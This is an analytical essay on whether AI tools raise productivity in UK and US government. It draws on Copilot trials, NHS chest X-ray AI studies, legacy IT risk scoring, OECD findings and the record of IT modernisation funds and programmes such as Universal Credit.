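DWP gave licences to central office staff, such as policy, finance and digital teams, but not to Jobcentre staff, who deal with claimants. Its trial therefore provides little evidence about connected AI. The cross-government trial included caseworkers. About three-quarters of staff in operational roles agreed that Copilot improved productivity, but the Government Digital Service did not count how many cases the caseworkers closed.

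Even so, office staff probably saved some time without a legacy system being replaced. DWP's largest time saving was in searching for information. An assistant that finds scattered documents may be more useful where filing is poor. If so, AI would partly replace data repair for that task rather than depend on it. None of the three trials tested this by comparing offices with good and bad filing.

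### How saved minutes get lost

In December 2025 a DSIT minister was still quoting the 26-minute figure to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Public Sector*). Three months later Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, wrote to the Cabinet Office to ask how such a "curiously specific" figure had been calculated and whether the calculation left out any groups or tasks (House of Commons, 2026, *AI efficiencies*). He also asked how saved time would become a benefit to the public sector, and whether that benefit would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. Government Digital Service had published its method nine months earlier, which answers the question of how the figure was calculated. The question about benefits matters more, because forecasters have built national savings estimates on figures like this one.

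Suppose a tool saves each of 100 caseworkers 20 minutes a day, and a case takes an hour. Together they gain 33 hours a day, enough to close 33 more cases. They will close fewer if they have to check or redo the tool's work. One DWP user checked whether Copilot's search results were relevant and decided it would have been better to do the job by hand from the start.

Staff may also use the tool for work they would not otherwise have done. The Department for Business and Trade adjusted its diary figures for this and for discarded Copilot output, counting all the time staff spent on either as a loss.

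| Average hours saved per task | As reported | After unused outputs | After unused outputs and extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Research summaries | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Extra tasks account for most of the fall in the data analysis figure, from 2.0 hours to 0.6. An analysis that nobody had time for before may be worth having, so counting these tasks purely as a loss is harsh, but they do not help the department finish its existing work faster.

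Some of the remaining time comes in pieces too small to use, though how much this matters depends on the job. A caseworker who finishes a claim four minutes early can start on the next one in the pile, but one with fixed phone appointments may just have a longer gap before the next call. In the example, if checking takes five of the 20 minutes and extra tasks take another five, the 100 caseworkers gain about 17 hours. If half of that falls in short gaps between appointments, they close eight extra cases a day instead of 33.

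What staff do with the usable time also matters. At DWP, 89% of those who saved time said they spent it on other work, but the department did not measure what that work produced. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used the time to attend training sessions or take a lunchtime walk. That department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But the department collected little data on the question, so it could have missed a real gain.

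Finally, the eight extra cases have to go through the next stage of processing. If a second team approves every award and already has a backlog, claimants will wait as long as before.

### Faster X-ray reports and the same wait

A later queue seems to have had this effect in a large NHS trial of connected AI. The trial, described in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), covered 93,326 chest X-rays at five hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals. Software took each image from the hospital, marked possible abnormalities and returned the result to the hospital's image archive. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted radiology staff to suspicious X-rays so they could report on those first.

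The alerts cut the median wait for a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time from X-ray to a CT scan, a more detailed image, was 53 days with or without them. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with the alerts and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Thirteen hours is about 1% of 46 days, and even an instant report would have saved only two days directly. The researchers hoped for a larger saving because an early report can lead to an early scan. In a smaller study involving some of them, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. In the new trial, only 172 scans took place on the same day as the X-ray. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza said in UCLH (2026), a statement from the London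 hospital trust that led the trial.

The trial can't rule out a modest benefit. Only 558 patients had lung cancer, and the results are compatible with a diagnosis up to 17% faster or 16% slower. Staff could also see the AI's marks on days without alerts, so Woznitza and colleagues tested the effect of reordering the queue, not of AI as a whole.

These hospitals had already connected the AI to their imaging systems. The later delays came from a shortage of scanner appointments, clinic slots and staff, so replacing old computers would not have removed most of them. Better connections might still help. UCLH reports that the researchers want an AI alert to trigger the CT booking, clinical review and specialist referral before the patient leaves. That would require both links between several systems and free appointments to book.

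### Connecting AI in 66 hospital trusts

Many other trusts took much longer than planned to get a similar tool working. In 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 trusts, which it grouped into 12 regional networks. A team led from University College London followed ten of the networks, using 51 interviews, 166 documents and observations of 57 meetings and other events (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*).

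NHS England expected the networks to agree contracts by November 2023 and to start using the tools in December. The three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Across the programme, contracting took four to ten months longer than expected, according to Healthcare in Europe. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools on patients, and by June 2025, 43 (65%) were.

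Much of the early delay came from contracting problems and limited staff time rather than old computers. Losing bidders disputed the decisions, some through legal challenges. The networks had no power to sign contracts for their member trusts, and hospital staff had little spare time during a busy winter.

Differences between computer systems then added to the work. An AI tool has to collect images from a hospital's archive and return its findings to the system that radiologists work from. Trusts had bought these systems from different suppliers, so engineers often had to connect the tool separately in each trust. One network avoided this repetition because it had already standardised its IT. It could also write a single set of codes for urgent scans and introduce them in all its trusts at once. Another network used the programme to move its trusts to a common image archive, which delayed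 the AI tool but may make later ones easier to add.

These two networks are direct evidence that shared infrastructure speeds up the introduction of connected AI, though they do not show how many months the better systems saved. In the three networks studied closely, the tool was first used about two to six months after signing, compared with about one month in the original plan. During that time, engineers connected the tool, suppliers trained staff, and each trust ran its own safety and data protection checks. Ramsay and colleagues do not say how much of the delay each of these caused.

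Poor data also made it harder to find out whether the AI was worth having. NHS England required trusts to report figures from before and after they introduced the tools. Seven networks struggled to supply these figures quickly, because staff had to combine records from several sources and many trusts could not do this automatically. A hospital with poor data may therefore report no benefit even if its AI works well, which would make the link between good data and successful AI look stronger than it is.

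Ramsay and colleagues finished collecting their main evidence before most trusts had switched the tools on, so they could study the delay but not productivity. Even a perfectly connected tool might have saved little reading time, because staff had to assess each scan themselves before looking at the AI's result.

### A trial that would isolate infrastructure

To find out how much infrastructure matters, researchers could introduce the same tool at sites with different systems and compare the gains. They would want to know

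(output with AI − output without AI, at well-connected sites) − (output with AI − output without AI, at poorly connected sites)

A positive result would mean that AI helps more where systems are better, and a negative result would mean that AI partly makes up for bad systems. For a benefits agency, the output measure should be correct decisions per staff hour, including the hours of the people who check the tool's work and keep it running.

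Researchers could compare each site with itself by switching the tool on for random days, as Woznitza and colleagues did with their alerts. Benefit claims often take longer than a day to process, so an agency could instead choose at random which claims the tool handles. Either method would give a fair estimate of what AI adds at each site, but it would not explain why AI adds more at some sites than at others, because an office with well-connected IT systems may also have better managers.

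A department that is replacing its systems one office at a time could solve this by choosing the order at random. It could then compare what AI adds in offices that have new systems with what it adds in those still waiting. A cheaper option is to vary the AI tool's access to records within one office. The tool could read the claimant's records for a random half of claims, and only the application and official guidance for the rest. The same caseworkers and managers would deal with both halves, so any difference in output would come from access to the records. This would work only where the tool is already connected to the records, and it would measure the value of that connection but not the cost of building it.

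A second study of the NHS programme includes part of such a comparison. In *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) planned to include both trusts with their own imaging systems and trusts that share a regional platform. They also asked whether IT infrastructure influences what AI achieves. But they studied only trusts that had already introduced the AI, and they chose the three they would study most closely partly because those trusts were likely to have good data. This leaves out the hospitals where poor infrastructure may have done the most harm.

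Researchers in central government would first have to identify the poorly connected sites. Checking whether the tool can read and update the records it needs would work better than using DSIT's severity scores for legacy systems, which are a poor guide to inefficiency.

The trial would also have to be large. If researchers divide the claims equally among the four groups in the formula, the margin of error on the difference between two gains is twice the margin on AI's average gain. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many claims. So if 5,000 claims are enough to detect that AI saves five minutes on average, detecting that it saves five minutes more at well-connected sites would take about 20,000. The trial would also need more than one site of each kind. With only one modern office and one old one, researchers could not separate the effect of the systems from the effect of the managers,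 however many claims they studied.

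## Are old systems the main obstacle, or are rules, skills and organisation?

Until departments run a trial like that, poor systems and data are only one of several possible explanations for AI's modest results in government. Some reformers blame the rules that agencies have accumulated, and others blame a lack of training or weak management. If the rules are the main obstacle, a department that replaces its computers will spend a lot of money on a new system that applies the same rules.

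### Old systems and poor data

The Public Accounts Committee emphasises old technology most. Its March 2025 report on AI warned that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk legacy systems still had no money for repairs, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. In April 2026 the committee's chair pressed DSIT to say which legacy systems it would fix first. One reason he gave for not waiting was reduced capacity to support AI, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

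After surveying 87 public bodies, the National Audit Office concluded in 2024 that large gains from AI would require a realistic plan for ageing IT, better data and more skilled staff. It also said that departments would have to change their business processes and workforces.

Old systems can result from bad organisation. Most of the bodies DSIT profiled for its review said budgets favoured new programmes over the steady improvement of existing systems. If so, replacements will age in the same way unless the budgeting changes too.

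### Rules that software reproduces

Jennifer Pahlka, who helped set up the US Digital Service in the White House, thinks the complexity of old systems comes largely from the rules they carry out. In ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, a 2026 interview, she said New Jersey's unemployment insurance is governed by 7,119 pages of active regulations. Software that follows all of them will be complicated in any programming language. On the television programme Amanpour and Company, she said the tender for a planned replacement system had roughly 6,700 requirements. In her view, the buyers were trying to recreate all the old system's complexity on new technology.

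AI can help people find rules worth removing. For example, Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) described how researchers scanned 500 million words of state law and found rapid growth in reporting requirements. Pahlka points out, however, that AI can rewrite a law but cannot get it passed, and that almost every bad rule benefits somebody.

Rules about technology cause a separate problem. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, described how an American security law lets software teams choose the relevant protective measures from a list of about 300. In practice, several layers of managers have to approve each launch, most of them can't judge which measures matter, and nobody wants to take the blame for leaving one out. Teams therefore carry out all 300, which can add months or years to a project. Pahlka feared that President Biden's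 order on AI would be applied just as rigidly, but his successor revoked it in January 2025, before anyone could see whether she was right.

Rules also cause some data problems. Pahlka cites a review of 25 federal agencies that had to assess racial equity in their programmes. Of these, 21 reported serious data problems, which she attributes largely to laws that protect privacy and limit how much paperwork agencies can impose on the public. An official in one of those agencies could truthfully answer in a survey that poor data was the obstacle, even though new computers would not remove it.

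Pahlka's evidence is mostly individual cases, and a page count is a rough guide to workload, since many pages may apply to only a few claimants. Her explanation is also hard to separate from the one that blames old systems, as Congress's choice of a flat $600 supplement in 2020 showed. When an old system struggles with complicated rules, either simplifying the rules or improving the system can be enough.

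Ann Lewis (2026), writing for the Niskanen Center in *AI in government*, also argues that the primary barrier is the structures and habits of government, including excessive risk management and approvals from several offices. Yet one of her best examples is the federal personnel office, which keeps paper retirement files underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. An AI tool could extract data from scanned files, but processing would hardly speed up while staff still had to fetch the paper by hand. This example supports repairing data at least as strongly as it supports reorganising the office.

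### Twenty hours of training in Brazil

Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, argues that the main barrier is a lack of training. He developed a 20-hour course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District, covering how language models work, how to instruct them, which tasks suit them, and the law on data protection and confidentiality. Two internal control units, in the departments of health and economic development, then used free versions of commercial AI tools to build custom assistants, which they loaded with the regulations and reference documents for their field. The health unit handled confidential disciplinary cases, so its staff could not enter protected case data into the tools.

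At the health unit, the average time to process a case fell by 18.2% in 2024, from about 18 days to 15. At the second unit it halved in 2025, and the number of technical reports rose by 85%.

Neither unit had a comparison group, and a lot changed besides the training. The Federal District created the health unit's advisory office only in October 2023, and Gomes took charge of it. The year before the improvement was also unusual, because another office passed on a batch of overdue cases in August 2023 and the unit had to produce 17% of its annual rulings in one month, partly by working on days off. A new office, a new manager or a return to normal workloads could each have shortened processing times. Gomes discloses that he designed the method, taught the course, managed both units and signed the official report on the first unit.

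Processing time doesn't measure productivity either. A case that takes 18 days may need only a few hours of work, and much of the improvement could have come from shorter waits between steps.

The study is more persuasive as evidence that access to technology was probably not the main obstacle for drafting and analysis. The tools were free and staff could already open them in a browser, but the health unit was not using them before the training. That conclusion fits the police and hospital studies, in which computers helped mainly where management or skills were strong. But both Brazilian units already had an electronic system that recorded how long their cases took, so their results are weak evidence about offices with scattered records.

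### What legacy severity measures

DSIT has admitted that its severity scores are a poor guide to wasted staff effort, which is some of the best evidence against the simple explanation that old systems are the main obstacle. Emran Mian, the department's most senior official, said this in a letter of 21 May 2026, quoted by Beyond the Vote, explaining why DSIT could not use its existing data to list the systems to fix first.

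The scoring method helps to explain the mismatch. Under the UK government's *Guidance on the Legacy IT Risk Assessment Framework*, officials give each system seven scores from 1 to 6 for how likely it is to have problems, and six scores from 1 to 5 for how much harm a failure would do. For each group, they average the mean and the highest score. They then multiply the two results, and a system with 16 or more is "red-rated". The harm scores include staff time only as hours lost or added after an outage, so they leave out the hours that staff lose every day while the system works normally.

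Take two invented systems, each with 4 for every kind of impact. The first never breaks down, but staff have to retype everything it holds. It gets a 6 for failing to meet business needs and a 1 on the other six likelihood criteria:

((6 + 6 × 1) ÷ 7 + 6) ÷ 2 × 4 ≈ 15.4

The second is out of support and insecure, but it shares its data well and nobody has to work around it. It gets two 6s and five 1s:

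((2 × 6 + 5 × 1) ÷ 7 + 6) ÷ 2 × 4 ≈ 16.9

Only the second system is red-rated, so a department that followed the ratings would fix it first. That may be the right choice for security, but staff would still have to retype information.

Despite the finding in Mian's letter, old systems may still waste a lot of staff time, because two systems that cannot exchange data create work even if neither is at risk of failing. The finding therefore weakens the case for replacing the oldest or riskiest systems first more than the case for connecting records. DSIT also had a reason to stress the limits of its data, because it was explaining why it would miss the committee's six-month deadline. The committee thought DSIT already knew enough to set priorities.

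The UK government has since dropped the scores. Its *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, from August 2026, classes a system as legacy if it creates an unacceptable burden or risk on any of seven criteria. One of these is reliance on another legacy system, so a modern online form could count as legacy if it has an old system behind it. But the thresholds depend on how much risk the responsible official will tolerate, so two departments could classify the same system differently. None of the criteria is specifically about staff hours.

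### The OECD's list of obstacles

The most systematic international list of obstacles to using AI in government comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, written for the OECD's 2025 review of the subject, separates obstacles common to all government functions from those that vary by function.

| Obstacle | Where the OECD found it |
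|---|---|
| Skills | All functions; the most common obstacle |
| Data quality and sharing | All functions |
| Lack of practical guidance | All functions; examples include procurement and tax |
| Risk aversion | All functions; examples include procurement and anti-corruption work |
| Difficulty showing results | All functions |
| Inflexible or unclear law | Varies; examples include tax and procurement |
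| High or uncertain cost | Varies; examples include tax and public services |
| Legacy systems | Varies; examples include public financial management |

Data problems are therefore more widespread than legacy systems on this list, although British debate usually treats the two together. The data problems are only partly technical. Governments often hold the data they need, but agencies cannot get it from each other because the rules forbid sharing, staff are unsure what the rules allow, or approval takes months. The OECD attributes most of these difficulties to weak data governance, meaning that nobody manages data collection and sharing across government as a whole.

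Legacy systems may rank low partly because few governments have studied them. Most of the OECD's figures on how they affect AI are British, and it notes that most other governments have not done the analysis. The OECD's choice of cases could also hide the problem. It tended to select AI projects already in use because more information about them was public, so a project that officials abandoned because an old system could not supply the data would be less likely to be included.

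The OECD also interviewed an unnamed central government AI lab with about 10,000 monthly users. The lab spends only around €3,500 a month on AI cloud services, out of a budget of about €17.5 million. Six of its roughly 27 staff are delivery managers who handle policy and bureaucracy so that the engineers don't have to. New infrastructure also mattered. Once the lab had built reusable cloud systems and templates, the time to deploy a tool fell from three weeks to 30 minutes.

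### Why surveys cannot find the binding obstacle

Much of the evidence for rankings like the OECD's comes from asking officials what holds them back. In a survey of British officials by the software company SAS, 67% named cost, 63% skills and 57% legacy systems. Those figures add up to 187%, so at least 44% of the officials named more than one of the three. The answers show how common each obstacle is, but not which single obstacle a department would need to remove to raise output.

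Suppose an AI tool needs a connection to a benefits database, legal permission to read it, and staff who know how to use the results. A department that starts with none of these and adds the connection, then the permission and finally the training will see output rise only after the training. Its managers may conclude that skills were the real obstacle, but they might have blamed the database if the connection had come last.

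Officials also name the obstacles they have already run into. A department that uses AI only to draft documents will have noticed licence fees and untrained staff, but it may not have discovered that its payment system cannot accept instructions from another program. As departments move to connected AI, officials could rank legacy systems higher as an obstacle even if the systems have not got worse.

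Commercial interests are another reason for caution. SAS and Salesforce, whose five-country survey found that 60% of public sector respondents named a lack of skills, both sell software. Deloitte, which also surveyed officials, sells consulting. But commercial interests can't fully explain the results. The National Audit Office has nothing to sell to public bodies, and 70% of those it asked in Britain called skills a barrier.

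An agency could run an experiment to find out whether it needs both trained staff and an AI tool with access to records, which counting survey answers cannot establish. It could offer training to a random half of its offices and give the tool access to records in a separately chosen random half. Some offices would then have both, some one and some neither. If access raised output only in the offices with trained staff, the agency would know that it needed both.

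### Estonia, Denmark and Singapore

If good data infrastructure is decisive, AI should help most in countries that already have it. Denmark has given residents a personal number since 1968, which lets agencies match records about the same person. Estonian agencies have exchanged data through a shared system called X-Road since 2001. In Singapore, people can fill in many government forms with details the state already holds.

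Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues (2025), in *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)*, compared Estonia, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. They describe government AI as four layers: shared digital infrastructure, data for policy, automated processes, and the services people use. They argue that weak foundations often limit what a government can build on top. Their account of how the layers depend on each other is plausible, but a comparison of four countries cannot show how much shared registers contribute to productivity.

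The number of digital services a government offers does not measure its gain from AI either. A pre-filled tax return requires accurate records and ordinary software. Good registers may even leave AI less to do. Suppose AI cuts the staff time for a claim from ten minutes to five in Estonia, and from 60 minutes to 50 in Britain. Britain saves twice as many minutes per claim, but Estonia saves a larger share of its time, 50% against about 17%. A comparison of countries could therefore support either side, depending on whether it measured savings in minutes or percentages.

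The OECD reports a measured gain from Singapore, where one agency saved about €44,000 and more than 150 days of staff time by using AI hiring tools to process more than 3,000 applications for a management programme. At eight hours a day, that is about 24 minutes per application. But the agency used products available on the market, and job applicants normally supply their own details, so an employer in a country without shared registers could probably have saved as much.

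An example from Austria depends more on data. Its finance ministry analysed 6.5 million tax and customs cases in 2023 and collected about €185 million in extra tax as a result, according to the OECD. Such analysis needs many consistent records. But extra revenue does not measure output per staff hour, and the figure does not show what the same tools would have found in worse data.

These countries also differ from Britain in ways that have little to do with computers. All three have far smaller populations, and Estonia rebuilt its public administration after independence in 1991, with fewer old systems to replace. Shared registers also depend on laws that let agencies exchange data and on a public that accepts a common identity number. Technology, law and organisation would probably all have contributed if Estonian agencies did gain more from AI.

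A fairer test would compare countries across different tasks. Better managers or more skilled staff should help with both drafting letters and deciding claims, whereas shared registers should help mainly with claims. If Estonian and British officials saved the same amount of time on letters but the Estonians saved much more on claims, shared registers would be the more likely explanation.

### Different obstacles for different tasks

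Skills and management matter most for drafting, summarising and searching guidance. The Brazilian units and the Copilot trials both suggest that staff can save some time on these tasks without new infrastructure. The gains on a single step can be large. The OECD reports that an AI system in Peru cut the time needed to draft a domestic violence protection order from three hours to 40 seconds, but the rest of the court's process determines how much sooner a victim gets protection.

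Old systems and poor data are more likely to be the main obstacle when the tool has to check facts the state already holds, detect fraud across several databases or enter a payment. Training staff will not give the tool access to records it cannot read. Departments should still find out whether the barrier is technical or legal, because an API will not help if the law forbids sharing the data.

AI should reduce the work of finding the right rule in complicated regulations, because current models can search thousands of pages quickly, but it can't remove the steps that a rule requires. For example, a carer seeking extra Pension Credit must claim Carer's Allowance. A tool connected to the relevant systems could prepare that claim in minutes, but DWP would still have to process it until Parliament changed the law.

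Organisation matters most where work passes between offices, because each handover can create a queue like the one for CT scans. Managers can sometimes remove an approval step without changing the IT systems, unless the step exists because nobody trusts the records.

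## How well has government modernisation gone, and why is it put off?

Where a task depends on an old system, AI can't help fully until the department has replaced or connected that system. American and British auditors have followed this work for years and describe some useful finished projects, a few expensive disappointments, and a lot of urgent work that lacks a complete plan or money.

### Ten critical American systems

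In June 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government for Congress, named the ten old systems that most needed modernising. By February 2025 agencies had finished three, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). They planned to finish four more in the next few years and two in five years or more, and had set no date for the remaining one.

GAO chose these systems because they were in the worst condition, and such systems are probably harder to replace than most. The three-out-of-ten figure is therefore not a success rate for modernisation in general.

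For its 2025 list, GAO asked 24 large agencies to each name the three systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, such as age, running cost and security risk, and picked the worst 11. Those 11 were 41 years old on average, seven had known security weaknesses, and four had been on the 2019 list. Only three had a complete modernisation plan, which GAO defines as one with milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system. The Departments of Defense and Energy had no plan for theirs. Agencies had still begun work on seven of the eight systems whose plans were missing or incomplete.

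Better oversight has not solved the problem. Since 2009 the federal government has tried a public dashboard of project ratings, face-to-face reviews of troubled projects, a 25-point reform plan, two in-house teams of technologists, and a law giving agencies' technology chiefs more power. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) counts 1,881 recommendations on federal IT since 2010 and reports that agencies had carried out about three-quarters of them. GAO still finds that projects too often run late, cost too much and contribute little, which it blames on poor planning, vague requirements and weak supervision.

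### The Technology Modernization Fund

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to pay for work that agencies' ordinary budgets do not cover. An agency proposes a project, a board chaired by the federal chief information officer evaluates it, and the agency repays some or all of the money, normally within five years. By June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects, according to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026). Agencies expected 24 of these to save a total of $1.06 billion. They expected other benefits, such as better security, from another 37 and had cancelled the remaining seven.

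Actual savings came to $13.5 million, or 1.3% of the forecast. The office that runs the fund had cost $21.2 million by the end of 2024.

GAO did not find the low figure surprising. An agency pays for a new system first, often runs it alongside the old one for a while, and saves money only after switching the old one off. Of the 24 projects, 21 were not due to deliver all their savings until the 2027 financial year or later, and these account for 98% of the total expected savings. Twelve of them run to 2030 or beyond.

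That timetable explains only part of the shortfall. Thirteen projects had saved nothing by June 2025, but only eight had planned to start saving after September of that year, so at least five were due to start by the end of that month. Those eight account for $129 million of the forecast, so most of the forecast savings were expected from projects that should already have been saving something or were about to. The largest, a new network for the Department of Agriculture, accounts for $579 million. It had saved $4 million and would need to save about $92 million a year to reach its target by September 2031.

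The Department of Veterans Affairs has also cut its forecast of savings from a new way of checking veterans' identities. In June 2026 it told GAO that it had lowered the figure from $210 million to $35 million, because its first estimate had left out software licences that it went on paying for. This revision alone cuts the fund's expected savings by a sixth, to about $885 million, which is less than the fund has invested.

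The General Services Administration, which manages the fund, objects that GAO's total leaves out avoided costs, which are what agencies would otherwise have spent. GAO agrees that including them would raise the total. But the narrower measure is more useful to an official forecasting budgets, because it is close to the amount of money that can be taken out of a budget or spent elsewhere.

Six completed projects had been running long enough for GAO to compare their savings with the forecasts. Two had met their targets or were on track.

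| Completed project | Invested ($m) | Expected savings ($m) | Saved by June 2025 ($m) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing department: mainframe moved to the cloud | 13.9 | 48.2 | 0 | Migration and transition cost more than planned |
| Labor: certificate processing | 3.5 | 6.5 | 1.6 | On track to 2029 |
| Agriculture: specialty crops system | 8.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 | Department dropped some functions |
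| General Services Administration: applications | 7.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | Agency dropped planned work |
| Agriculture: cloud adoption | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Early savings did not recur |
| Agency for International Development: security | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Met its target |

If the Labor project finishes on target, the six projects will have saved about $11.4 million of an expected $62.2 million, or 18%. The Department of Housing and Urban Development's mainframe project accounts for 95% of the shortfall. The other five would save about four-fifths of what their agencies forecast.

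The housing department moved its programs off the old mainframe, and its annual costs fell afterwards. But officials told GAO in March 2026 that the project would never save money compared with the department's earlier spending, because moving to the cloud and running the transition had cost too much. The new platform might still make it easier to connect an AI tool, a benefit that GAO's figures would not include.

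The UK Treasury's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) presented the American fund as a model in which savings from modernisation repay the original money and create a "self-sustaining cycle". Savings of $13.5 million are too small to sustain a fund of $1 billion. Agencies must make their repayments whether or not they save anything, but under rules from February 2024 a new project normally had to repay only half of its funding. The fund therefore depends on new money from Congress unless repayments rise a lot. Since May 2025 its managers have given priority to projects that will repay in full.

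The fund's authority to make new investments was due to expire at the end of September 2026, but Congress extended it in a stopgap spending bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The House passed the bill by 370 votes to 48, but it funds the government only until 11 December, according to Edwards (2026), in *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*. The fund therefore got about ten more weeks, rather than the proper renewal that the Federation of American Scientists, in *Pass S.3306/H.R.2985*, had urged Congress to agree before the September deadline.

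*New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) lists four new Technology Modernization Fund projects worth $83.4 million. Of this, $52.3 million will replace an old payroll system that pays hundreds of thousands of federal employees. Another $10 million will merge ten environmental review systems at the Department of Agriculture and add AI to pick out the simplest applications. The fund expects this to save 1.8 million staff hours a year, roughly the work of 1,000 full-time employees. If that forecast proves right, the savings will be very large for a $10 million project, but few of the fund's earlier forecasts have come true so far. Because the project combines new systems with AI, its results will not show how much either would have saved alone.

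### Major programmes in Britain

According to DSIT, official assessors rated only 9% of the British government's major technology programmes "green" in March 2023, meaning that success was highly likely. The other 91% will not necessarily fail, because most programmes are rated between green and red, and a rating records only the assessors' confidence at the time. Technology programmes were also 60% more likely than others to be rated red. This is a relative figure, so if 10% of other programmes were red, 16% of technology programmes would be.

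Money for repairs is also short. The government's digital plan for 2022 to 2025 promised a repair plan for each of its highest-risk legacy systems, but 21 of them were still unfunded in March 2025, Computer Weekly reported. Money alone would not have been enough at National Savings and Investments (NS&I), the state-owned savings bank, which began a programme in 2020 to modernise its operations and cut its running costs. The Public Accounts Committee's *NS&I’s transformation programme* (2026) reports that assessors rated the programme red two years in a row, and that NS&I has been "resetting" it since 2024 with few results.

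The UK parliamentary committee concluded that NS&I lacked the skills for the job. The committee also criticised an over-ambitious timetable and a "good news culture" that can stop organisations learning from mistakes.

### Universal Credit before and after its reset

Britain's Universal Credit programme had the same faults earlier. It first failed and then succeeded as an IT project under the same department and with the same policy, so it is a better guide to why such projects fail or succeed than a comparison of two unrelated agencies.

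Ministers wanted Universal Credit, a new benefit, fully in place by 2017. In September 2013 the National Audit Office reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had chosen an ambitious timetable without a detailed plan of how the service would work. The programme team had a "fortress" mentality and reported good news upwards while problems grew. By then DWP had spent £425 million and written off £34 million of new software.

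After a review that year, DWP kept the first system running for simple claims while a small team built a second one. The team tested the new system on a few claimants in the London borough of Sutton from late 2014, fixed problems, and gradually added jobcentres until the service covered the whole country at the end of 2018. About 950,000 people applied in the second half of March 2020, when the pandemic arrived, and the system kept working, partly because DWP also moved thousands of staff onto claims. In American states, by contrast, unemployment websites crashed that year.

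Besides its method, the second attempt had the advantages of more time and lessons from the first failure. But in 2018 the National Audit Office put the new service's running cost at £699 per claim, against a long-term target of £173. DWP was still moving people off the old benefits in 2025, eight years after the original deadline. A replacement can provide a reliable service long before it delivers the promised savings.

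New Jersey's unemployment insurance team made small improvements every few days during and after the pandemic, rather than attempting a single large replacement, according to HM Treasury. The Treasury cites this as a success but gives no figures for savings or waiting times. The state had kept its COBOL programs, so this is more an example of improving the service around an old system than of replacing one.

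### A few disasters account for most overruns

The American fund's completed projects, where one mainframe caused nearly all of the shortfall, fit a wider pattern in which a few IT projects go far worse than the rest. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier of Oxford University examined 1,471 IT projects, most of them in public agencies, in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average project cost 27% more than planned, which a department could cover with a reserve. But one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%.

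The average for the other five-sixths follows from those figures:

(27% − 200% ÷ 6) ÷ (5 ÷ 6) ≈ −8%

The other projects came in slightly under budget. So a department that plans a £10 million replacement will probably spend a little over £9 million, rather than the average of about £12.7 million, but it has a one-in-six chance of spending around £30 million. The split is partly a result of the method, since Flyvbjerg and Budzier picked out the extreme projects after seeing the results. Nobody has a reliable way to identify them in advance.

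Dividing the work into parts limits how much money is lost if a project goes wrong. If a department replaces a system in ten steps budgeted at £1 million each, and the first step costs three times its budget, managers can stop after losing £3 million. DWP's trial in Sutton served the same purpose. This works only when each part is useful before the others are finished, and some systems are difficult to divide. A payroll office, for example, cannot pay half of an employee's salary from the new system and half from the old one.

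### Why departments put the work off

The US federal government spends about 80% of its IT budget on running existing systems, according to GAO. In Britain, DSIT found that DWP and NHS England spend as much as 70% to 85% of their technology budgets on upkeep. A high share is normal, since the comparable figure is 67% to 70% in heavily regulated private industries and about 60% in the most digitally advanced firms. The danger is that upkeep costs grow and leave less for everything else. If a department spends £80 million of a fixed £100 million budget on upkeep and that cost rises by 3% a year, the amount left for everything else falls from £20 million to about £7 million after five years.

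Replacement ought to free that money, since DSIT reports that legacy systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern ones. But the saving comes slowly. For example, an old system might cost £4 million a year to run and a modern one £1 million. Building the new one might take three years and £12 million, and the old one has to keep running in the meantime.

| Invented figures | Total saved compared with keeping the old system |
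|---|---|
| After 3 years | −£12 million |
| After 5 years | −£6 million |
| After 7 years | £0 |
| After 10 years | £9 million |

British spending reviews usually look one to three years ahead, and the Treasury typically also considers a five-year period. This project loses money over either period, although it is a good investment over ten years.

Ministers work to even shorter timescales. DWP expects its Service Modernisation Programme to take about five years to produce a net return, but five people served as Work and Pensions Secretary between the start of 2022 and the end of 2025. A minister who starts such a programme has to fund it and take the blame for any disruption, while a successor announces the savings.

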